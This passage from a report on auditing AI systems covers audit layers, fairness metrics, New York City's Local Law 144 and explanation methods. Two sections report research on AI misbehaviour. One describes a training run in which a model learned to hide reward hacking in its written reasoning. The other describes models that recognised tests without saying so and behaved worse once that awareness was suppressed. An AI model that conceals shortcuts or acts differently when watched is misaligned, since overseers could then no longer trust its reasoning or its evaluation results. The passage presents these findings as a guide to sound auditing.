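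The audit is limited by its criteria, because in stage 2 the auditors confirm that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. Two hiring companies might both calculate their tools' impact ratios every month, but one investigates any ratio below 0.8 and the other only those below 0.6. If both follow their rules and the certifier accepts their risk assessments, both can be certified. A job applicant could not tell from the certificates that the second company tolerates a much larger gap between groups.

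LRQA does test some controls, including a representative sample of those that affect the quality of a product. Its auditors might confirm that the monthly calculation takes place and that someone reads the result. This is useful because a company can write a good rule and then forget about it. But it tests only the control, and the tool itself could still have a ratio of 0.7 on the day the auditors visit.

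ISO allows a product certifier to use an organisation's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating the same checks, but the certifier would still need criteria for the product.

### Linking governance, model and application audits

Auditing an organisation differs more from auditing a product for large language models, because one company often trains the model and others build on it. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme of governance, model and application audits that Brand and colleagues later adopted.

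Mökander and colleagues argue that all three layers are needed. A model audit alone is not enough because a model's risks are hard to assess without knowing where people will use it. Audits of individual applications, in turn, can't determine what the original developer should have done. Mökander and colleagues want auditors in each layer to take account of the results from the others. The table shows how that could work if the hiring company rebuilt its tool on a rented language model.

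| Audit | Possible finding | How another auditor could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer sometimes updates its model without repeating the bias tests | The application auditor retests the hiring tool after each update |
| Model | The model gives lower ratings to CVs with gaps between jobs | The application auditor tests the tool on pairs of CVs that differ only in such gaps |
| Application | The tool has begun rejecting more applicants over 55 | The governance auditor asks why the developer's release checks missed the change |

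In the last row, information goes back from the product to the company that trained the model. Without it, that company might never learn of the fault, and other firms that rent the same model could have the same problem.

Confidentiality hinders this exchange. The general rules for certifiers forbid them to disclose information about a client to a third party without the client's written consent, unless the law requires it. The language model's developer and the hiring company are separate clients, probably with separate auditors. The developer has little reason to let its auditor tell a customer about missing bias tests. Unless contracts or laws require the developer to pass such findings on, the hiring company's auditor may see only a certificate.

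Mökander and colleagues leave aside who should carry out the audits and how to make sure that someone acts on the results. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole frontier AI companies, which could let one auditor cover both the governance and model layers but would leave out the firms that build applications.

### Training that acts on a model's written reasoning

One of Google's training runs shows what an auditor can miss without process evidence. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. One kind of misbehaviour is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

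Developers can penalise such shortcuts during training. If the training also acts on the model's written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts instead of giving them up. Google estimated this effect by analysing an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The results are in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

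During the run, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and that this number rose by the same 26%, to 126. About 11 shortcuts would have been silent at the start and about 46 later, so silent shortcuts would have become about four times as common while the reasoning came to look much cleaner.

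Someone reading only the reasoning could therefore have concluded that the model was improving. An auditor who examined the solutions would have had a better chance of noticing the problem, so the case doesn't count against testing. Google also examined a comparable run where training no longer took the reasoning into account. That model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

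Without the training records, an auditor would have no particular reason to suspect that clean reasoning was weak evidence about this model, or to spend more time on its solutions. The records would need to include the settings and logs of the run itself, because a general description of the training might not mention whether it acted on the reasoning.

For now, outsiders have only Google's own account of what happened. The run was also small, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

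### Can good paperwork accompany a bad system?

People who favour process audits accept that these audits can become box-ticking. Raji and colleagues warn of this risk with checklists and recommend avoiding yes-or-no questions. A team building a photo booth will answer "yes" if asked "Did you consider privacy?", but if it has to describe what happens to a photograph after the customer leaves, an auditor can compare the description with the software. Raji and colleagues also mention the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened even though aviation has some of the most thorough records and design controls of any industry.

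Keeping records also takes time, and AI developers change their systems quickly, so the documents may describe a system that no longer exists. Raji and colleagues describe an audit as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and think the delay is worthwhile where the stakes are high. A lighter audit would probably be enough for a low-stakes system such as a photo booth.

The main reply to these objections is that tests can't cover every risk. In aerospace, the usual limit for a critical system is one failure in a billion hours of use. By the calculation used earlier for queries, an engineer would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for more than 340,000 years, or a fleet of a thousand for more than 340 years. Manufacturers therefore have to rely partly on evidence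 about how they designed and checked the system.

This reply is weaker for AI than for aircraft. An aerospace engineer can usually trace a safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it, and then to a check on that part. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that a model's parameters are hard to interpret, let alone connect to a requirement. A careful process may therefore produce a model with a fault that nobody involved could see. Auditors need other evidence because testing is limited, but that doesn't make a signed approval form good evidence.

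A record's usefulness depends on what the auditor can conclude from it. A log showing that the developers kept the test data separate from the training data makes the test score more believable, and a record of what they penalised during training helps the auditor interpret the model's reasoning. Minutes showing that a safety committee met are much less useful, unless they also show that the committee changed something.

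An auditor can check this by starting from a known failure. Suppose that for two weeks in March, the hiring tool wrongly rejected everyone who applied in Spanish. The auditor would look for records of the first complaint, who received it, the decision to correct the tool, and the test showing that the correction worked. If the company has no record of the episode, the auditor should trust its other paperwork less, even if it looks complete.

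## Fairness as an audit criterion

A company's records can show that its developers tested for bias, but an auditor still needs criteria for deciding which differences between groups matter and how large a difference to accept. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, found that surveys of fairness offered the most developed measurable criteria, and that few surveys offered such criteria for other principles. But different fairness measures often give conflicting results for the same tool.

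### Measures of fairness and the ideas behind them

Most of these measures are based on whether the tool selected each applicant and whether that applicant was qualified. For any group, let n be the number of applicants, q the number who are qualified, s the number the tool selects, and t the number who are both qualified and selected.

| Measure | Formula | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | s / n | How often the tool selects members of a group |
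| Impact ratio | (s / n) / (highest s / n of any group) | Groups should have similar chances of selection, as a proportion |
| Statistical parity difference | s_B / n_B − s_A / n_A | Groups should have similar chances of selection, in percentage points |
| Equalised odds | t_A / q_A = t_B / q_B, and (s_A − t_A) / (n_A − q_A) = (s_B − t_B) / (n_B − q_B) | Equally qualified people should have equal chances, whatever their group |
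| Predictive parity | t_A / s_A = t_B / s_B | Selection should be equally good evidence of being qualified in every group |

Equalised odds requires the tool to select the same share of qualified people in each group (the true positive rate) and the same share of unqualified people (the false positive rate). Predictive parity matters more to the employer, because recruiters may start to distrust the tool's recommendations for one group if the people it selects from that group turn out to be qualified less often than those from other groups.

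The impact ratio and the statistical parity difference don't depend on q or t, so an auditor can calculate them without knowing who was qualified. The main objection to them is that, because they leave out qualifications, they show a gap even when it comes entirely from a real difference in qualifications, as with the driving licences earlier.

The usual threshold for the impact ratio, 0.8, comes from the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which is disadvantage to a group, whether or not anyone intended it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) points out that the rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal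 law on workplace discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can defend a low ratio by showing that the job requires whatever the selection was based on.

### One tool, several verdicts

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for jobs, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. A hiring tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

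| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants (n) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified (q) | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and selected (t) | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and selected (s − t) | 50 | 70 |
| All selected (s) | 450 | 310 |

The tool selects 45% of group A and 31% of group B. The statistical parity difference is −14 percentage points. The impact ratio is 0.31 / 0.45 = 0.69, so the tool fails a threshold of 0.8. Equalised odds holds because the tool selects 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both groups. Predictive parity fails because 400 / 450 = 89% of the selected As are qualified, but only 240 / 310 = 77% of the selected Bs. Group B has more unqualified applicants, so the same 10% error rate means more of them are selected.

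Fixing the tool by one measure can make it worse by another. If the developers cut the number of unqualified Bs it selects from 70 to 30, 240 of the 270 selected Bs (89%) are qualified, the same share as among selected As. But the impact ratio falls to 0.60, and an unqualified B now has a 4% chance of selection, while an unqualified A still has a 10% chance.

To reach the impact ratio threshold of 0.8 without changing the results for group A, the tool has to select 360 Bs. If 20 of the extra 50 are qualified and 30 are not, the tool no longer satisfies equalised odds, and only 72% of the selected Bs are qualified. The company may not be able to do this by lowering the cut-off score for group B, because the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests.

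A result on equalised odds also depends on who was recorded as qualified. Suppose half of group B was qualified, but recruiters overlooked 200 of these people and recorded only 300. The figures in the table would not change, and equalised odds would still hold for the recorded data. The tool would select 240 of the 300 recorded as qualified. If it treated the other 200 like everyone else recorded as unqualified, it would select 20 of them. Qualified people in group B would then have a 260 / 500 = 52% chance of selection, against 80% in group A. An auditor who checked only equalised odds would pass the tool, while the impact ratio of 0.69 would at least give the auditor a reason to investigate.

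### Two impossibility results

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants, which violates equalised odds. The company behind COMPAS defended it on predictive parity, replying that a high rating was about equally accurate for both groups.

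The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be a group's base rate, q / n, which in the hiring example is the share of applicants who are qualified. Let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates, and PPV the share of selected people who are qualified. These quantities always satisfy

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

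If a tool has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ, so it cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds. The exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified person. Its false positive rate is zero in every group, so it can meet both criteria even if it misses many qualified people.

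Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three requirements:

- Calibration: within each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- Qualified people have the same average score in each group.
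- Unqualified people have the same average score in each group.

A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Calibration means that the average score in a group equals its base rate p. If x is the average score of the qualified people and y that of the unqualified,

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x).

Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if x = 1 and y = 0. Every qualified person then scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three requirements only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

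Equal selection rates conflict with equalised odds too. When base rates differ, a tool can satisfy both only if it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless for hiring.

### What the results mean for auditors

An auditor should not accept a requirement that a tool be exactly fair by every measure, because hardly any useful tool could meet it if base rates differ between groups. Somebody has to choose which measures to use, and the theorems provide no basis for preferring any one of them.

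The theorems also rule out less than people sometimes suppose, because audit criteria usually allow some tolerance and small differences in base rates cause only small conflicts. If 50% of group A and 48% of group B were qualified, the same tool would have an impact ratio of 0.97, and 88.9% of the selected As and 88.1% of the selected Bs would be qualified. It would pass a 0.8 threshold, satisfy equalised odds and miss predictive parity by less than one percentage point. The theorems also don't justify a tool that does badly on all the measures, since a better tool might improve on every one.

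The choice of measure should depend largely on how far the auditor trusts the record of who was qualified. A driving licence is easy to verify, so equalised odds makes sense for the driving job. If "qualified" only means that a past recruiter liked the CV, the impact ratio is safer because it doesn't rely on the recruiter's judgement. In either case the auditor can publish the other measures and the base rates with little extra work, so that readers who disagree with the choice can see how the tool did on the measure they prefer. The auditor has to choose the measure before the test, as with the threshold.

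### New York City fixes a measure by law

New York City made the choice by law with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law applies to automated employment decision tools, software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must commission a "bias audit" from an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules.

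The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, for each racial and ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must also report how many people were left out because their sex or race was unknown.

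The scoring rate can hide the gap that applicants face. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are men, the interview rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, a ratio of 0.43. The published audit would contain only the 0.92. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the law's metrics for this kind of mismatch with how employers use the tools.

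Local Law 144 also sets a metric without a threshold. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies with it by publishing the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In the terms used earlier, the result is closer to an evaluation than to an audit. The law does contain other requirements that an auditor can check, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) derives audit criteria from its text. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules still let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may even exclude some periods of past data if the report discloses this.

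The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore rent the same model and have different duties. If a company says that its recruiters give the tool's score and their own reading of the CV equal weight, it can conclude that it needs no audit, and applicants have no way to check this.

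### What employers published

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that their search and a follow-up survey found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice.

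These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company used the tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

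Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, people who work for audit providers said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several providers had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but the law gives employers a reason to. A ratio of 0.6 doesn't violate Local Law 144, but publishing it could help an applicant sue under another law. Failing to publish carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the agency enforcing the law relied on complaints. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which reduces the threat from the EEOC but doesn't stop private lawsuits.

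Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with Wright and colleagues' result than it seems to, because Gerchick and colleagues counted audits rather than ratios. An audit of two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and every combination of them contains 23 ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count toward the 53%.

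Some low ratios will occur by chance, as in the weekly checks described earlier, especially in audits that cover many small groups. If a law added a pass mark of 0.8 for every ratio, many tools that treat all groups alike would fail unless the law also set a minimum group size or required a statistical test.

Missing data can distort the ratios much more. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

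s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose the tool selected 80 of 200 black applicants, or 40%, and the most selected group has a rate of 45%. The reported impact ratio is 0.89. If another 100 applicants did not state their race, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.59, if all 100 are black and the tool rejected them, to 1.33, if all 100 are black and the tool selected them.

Under this method's assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the unrecorded applicants were spread across the groups in the same proportions as the recorded ones. Employers usually learn an applicant's race only if the applicant volunteers it, so better auditing alone won't supply the missing data.

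Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison when calculating the impact ratio. Mostly for this reason, 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the ratio is calculated as the law requires. Some auditors also had too little real data and used test data, as the rules allow. In one case they generated the applicants' scores at random, which gives no information about the tool. Several employers may also pool their data, so a reader can't always tell whose applicants an audit describes.

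One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

The agency responsible for the law had little preparation for it. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". It had received few complaints and no new resources for the task.

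In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

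The Comptroller's staff also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools during the two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). That number is weak evidence of how well employers behaved, since many applicants cannot know that a tool assessed them, and most of those who called may have reached the wrong office.

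The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The main duties under the law had not changed by August 2026, when Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) described them, and the law still set no required impact ratio. The city adopted *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how these tools affect employees. In May, a council member proposed an AI oversight office within the department to handle complaints and recommend enforcement.

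Enforcement may become stricter without a new law. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Stricter enforcement could lead to more published audits, but it would not make a ratio of 0.3 illegal under Local Law 144.

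A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from Local Law 144 but omits its bias audit. Employers will have to tell applicants what a hiring tool does and which data it uses. Courts may consider any testing for bias when they decide a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to test, but the law does not specify how to measure bias.

### When the system writes text

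All these measures are calculated from decisions. A language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant doesn't select anyone, so it has no selection rate. The model may also fall outside Local Law 144, whose rules refer to a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or ranking.

An auditor can still compare groups by choosing a property of the text to measure. Suppose the hiring company uses a language model to summarise CVs. The auditor submits 1,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and compares the summaries. If the model recommends an interview in 62% of the summaries for men and 58% of those for women, the ratio is 0.94. If it mentions leadership in 30% of the summaries for men and 18% of those for women, the ratio is 0.60. No rule determines which property matters. Someone also has to label the 2,000 summaries, and a labeller who reads "confident"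 as praise for men and criticism for women would distort the result.

The choice of task matters as well. Many tests of gender bias use very short outputs, such as the pronoun a model chooses for a nurse or an engineer. In *Bias in Language Models*, Kristian Lum, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues (2025) adapted the measures from these tests to longer, more realistic texts: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. Results on the short tests had no significant correlation with results on the realistic ones, and picking the least biased model by the short tests was no better than picking at random. The study covered gender and occupations, so other kinds of bias may behave differently, but it gives good reason not to treat a standard bias score as evidence about a particular product.

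Equal treatment can also be the wrong standard for text. A chatbot that gave men and women the same figure for their risk of breast cancer would mislead both. Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when groups should and should not be treated differently. They found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising differences that matter. An auditor who rewarded identical answers would encourage this fault.

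*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2025), by Anthis, Lum and others, argues that existing definitions of fairness either don't extend to general-purpose language models or are impractical for them, because there are too many possible uses, groups and characteristics to consider. This is a strong objection to certifying a general-purpose model as fair, but a weaker one to auditing one product with one use. For example, if a company's recruiters read a model's summaries of CVs before deciding whom to invite to interview, an auditor can calculate an impact ratio from their decisions. That ratio would reflect the recruiters' own preferences as well as the effect of the summaries. To separate the two, the auditor could randomly give some recruiters the CVs with summaries and others the CVs alone, and compare whom they invite.

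## Explainability and robustness as audit criteria

An impact ratio can show that a hiring tool rejects one group more often than another, but not which parts of the CVs led to the rejections. Auditors use explainability criteria to find that out, and robustness criteria to check whether the tool would still be right if the CVs or the applicants changed. Researchers have proposed metrics for both, but an auditor can often reverse the verdict by changing a metric's settings.

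### Readable models and added explanations

A developer can make a system explainable by using a model simple enough to read. Suppose a tool that screens applicants for driving jobs gives 20 points for a licence and 3 for each year of experience, and invites anyone with at least 50 points. An auditor can check by hand that an applicant with a licence and eleven years of experience scores 53.

Alternatively, the developer trains a complex model and uses separate software to estimate which inputs mattered to each decision. This estimate, called a post hoc explanation, can be wrong. For this reason, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

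Accuracy is the usual argument for complex models, and it often holds for images and text, but an auditor shouldn't assume it holds for tables of data. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained several models on two such tables. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and a neural network both reached an accuracy of 0.84 when predicting the risk rating that COMPAS had given a defendant. When predicting credit risk, logistic regression scored 0.74, the neural network 0.70 and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) 0.75. The credit test had only 200 records, so chance could explain these gaps, but neither result gives a lender much reason to prefer the neural network.

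There is no agreed limit on how complex a model can be and still count as readable, although five rules are easy to follow and a decision tree with 4,000 branches is not. An auditor could give recruiters a hiring model and some applications, and count how often they correctly predict its decisions. Even a good result wouldn't show that the recruiters can catch the model's errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people less able to notice and correct mistakes.

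### How LIME and SHAP assign importance

Two of the most popular post hoc methods are LIME and SHAP. Both can work from queries alone. To explain one applicant's score, LIME takes four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the application.
2. Run the tool on each copy and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the features to these scores, and report its coefficients as the importance of each feature.

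SHAP uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Let v(S) be the expected score when only the features in the set S have the applicant's values. With n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

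where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average change in the score from adding feature i, over all the orders in which one could add the features.

Suppose the average score is 30. The expected score is 40 given only the applicant's licence, 50 given only her experience, and 80 given both. Adding the licence first raises the score by 10 and adding it second raises it by 30, so its share is the average, 20. Experience adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 30. Together the two shares account for the 50 points between 30 and 80.

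The number of sets doubles with each extra feature. Seven features have 128 sets, which is few enough to calculate, but the hiring tool's thirty features have more than a billion. A version called KernelSHAP therefore estimates the shares from a sample of the sets.

LIME and SHAP can give different answers without either making a mistake. Suppose a tool adds 5 points to an applicant's score for each year of experience, up to ten years, and an applicant has 14. If LIME uses altered copies of her application with between 12 and 16 years, it will give experience an importance of zero, because the score stays the same. If SHAP compares her with an applicant who has four years, it will credit experience with 30 points. SHAP's figure helps explain why she scored well, while LIME's is more useful to someone deciding whether to work another year before applying.

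### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour. To measure it for LIME, an auditor can make 500 new copies of the application and compare the tool's decisions with those that LIME's weighted sum predicts. If they match for 460 copies, the fidelity is 92%. This figure can overstate the explanation's quality, because if the tool rejects 92% of the copies, an explanation that predicts rejection every time will get the same score.

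Another approach is to remove the features that the explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy falls. But outside auditors often can't retrain the model. Researchers can also compare an explanation with the true importance of each feature, but Krishna and colleagues point out that this is unknown in most real applications.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the auditor repeats it or makes a trivial change to the input. LIME generates altered copies of the input at random, so two runs on the same application may differ. The auditor can count how many of the five most important features appear in both runs, and increase the number of copies until the list stops changing. Krishna and colleagues settled on 3,000 copies for tabular data and 500 for text.

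A stable explanation isn't necessarily a good one. Software that named experience as the main reason for every decision would give perfectly stable explanations. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly because the model's behaviour does, for example at a cut-off score. An auditor who sets a very high threshold for stability may therefore favour explanations that hide these changes.

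A developer can also build a biased model for which LIME and SHAP give innocent-looking explanations, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020. An auditor should therefore treat explanations from a developer as weak evidence of fairness, even if their measured fidelity is high.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared most about which features were ranked as most important, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all thought the importance values could not be compared between methods.

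The researchers turned these concerns into six metrics. Four of them compare the top features, as in this example for the hiring tool:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | Experience (raises the score) | Licence (raises) | Gap between jobs (lowers) |
| Method 2 | Licence (raises) | Experience (raises) | Gap between jobs (raises) |

Both methods list the same three features, so feature agreement is 3/3 = 1. Only the gap has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. Two features have the same direction, so sign agreement is 2/3. No feature has both the same position and the same direction, so signed rank agreement is 0. The other two metrics compare how the two methods order a set of features that the user selects. An auditor who required agreement of at least 0.6 would pass this pair on feature agreement and sign agreement, but fail it on rank agreement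 and signed rank agreement.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that rely on gradients, using four datasets and eight models. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. For a model that sorted news by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

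Feature agreement looked somewhat better on the COMPAS data, but the test made that likely. The researchers compared the top five of seven features, so any two lists would share at least three. Random lists would have an average agreement of 0.71.

In the last part of the study, 25 people, about half of them from industry, each saw five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. The researchers picked the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods disagree in practice. When participants saw a disagreement, their reasons for choosing one explanation included the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with their intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition is especially risky for an auditor, who may reject the explanation that reveals an unexpected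 fault.

The paper's most quoted figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, comes from only 14 people who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested using a metric such as fidelity.

Later work explains much of the disagreement but does not remove it. Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju showed in 2022 that all six methods approximate the model with a simpler function, but use different sets of altered inputs and different measures of error. They also proved that no method can be best for every set of altered inputs. An auditor therefore has to decide which changes to the input matter, and can then choose the method that approximates the model most closely for those changes.

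In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and some similar methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model responds to a change in its input. They found that querying the model many times can work better once the auditor has a precise question. For example, an auditor can use the paired CVs described earlier, without SHAP, to test whether gaps between jobs lower an applicant's score.

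### Users, developers and regulators

In *Ethical AI Governance*, a review of evaluation methods, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) write that engineers, legal experts and users need different levels of transparency, and conclude that each group may need different criteria. The table gives possible criteria for the hiring tool.

| Reader | What the reader wants to know | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
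| Rejected applicant | What would have led to an invitation | Making the suggested change reverses the decision |
| Developer | Why the tool misjudges some applicants | The explanation predicts the tool's score closely, even for unusual applications |
| Regulator | Whether the tool relies on sex, ethnicity or a proxy for them | Changing these inputs, across a large sample, does not change the decisions |

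Suppose an explanation that gives three reasons predicts the tool's decision on 80% of altered copies of an application, and one that lists all thirty features predicts it on 97%. A fidelity threshold of 95% would rule out the short explanation, which is probably the only one most applicants would read, and a limit of three reasons would rule out the long one, which the developer needs to find faults. Neither would help the regulator much, because explaining one decision doesn't reveal a pattern across thousands.

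Unlike the other two criteria, the applicant's criterion can be met by an explanation that teaches people to exploit the tool. If changing "helped with deliveries" to "managed deliveries" gets applicants invited, telling them so would be accurate and would meet the criterion. A regulator might want to know about this weakness, but the employer would rather fix it than publish it.

### What the internals of a large model can show

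A list of important inputs is less useful for a large language model, which may process hundreds of pages before it acts. Auditors want to know what led the model to an action, and interpretability researchers look for the answer in its activations.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Reconstruction quality therefore resembles a test of fidelity, but it doesn't guarantee that the description is true as a person would read it, because the training doesn't directly reward accuracy or readability.

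In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool helped the auditors find cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the tool found signs of this belief in more than 5% of samples on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being in a test. The tool also raised false alarms in about 4% of samples from ordinary use, so a rate of 5% or 6% on a single evaluation would be weak evidence of it. The auditors had stronger evidence from making the tests more realistic, which changed the signal as expected.

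Changing a model's internals can also show that a good test score is misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, recounts how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the internal signal associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This is good evidence against the score of 0%, but it is not a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in use, because the researchers had altered the model and only partly removed its awareness of the test.

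Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons in open models can help an auditor discover hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Auditors should therefore be wary of claims that knowledge has been removed when the only evidence is that the model fails to answer questions about it.

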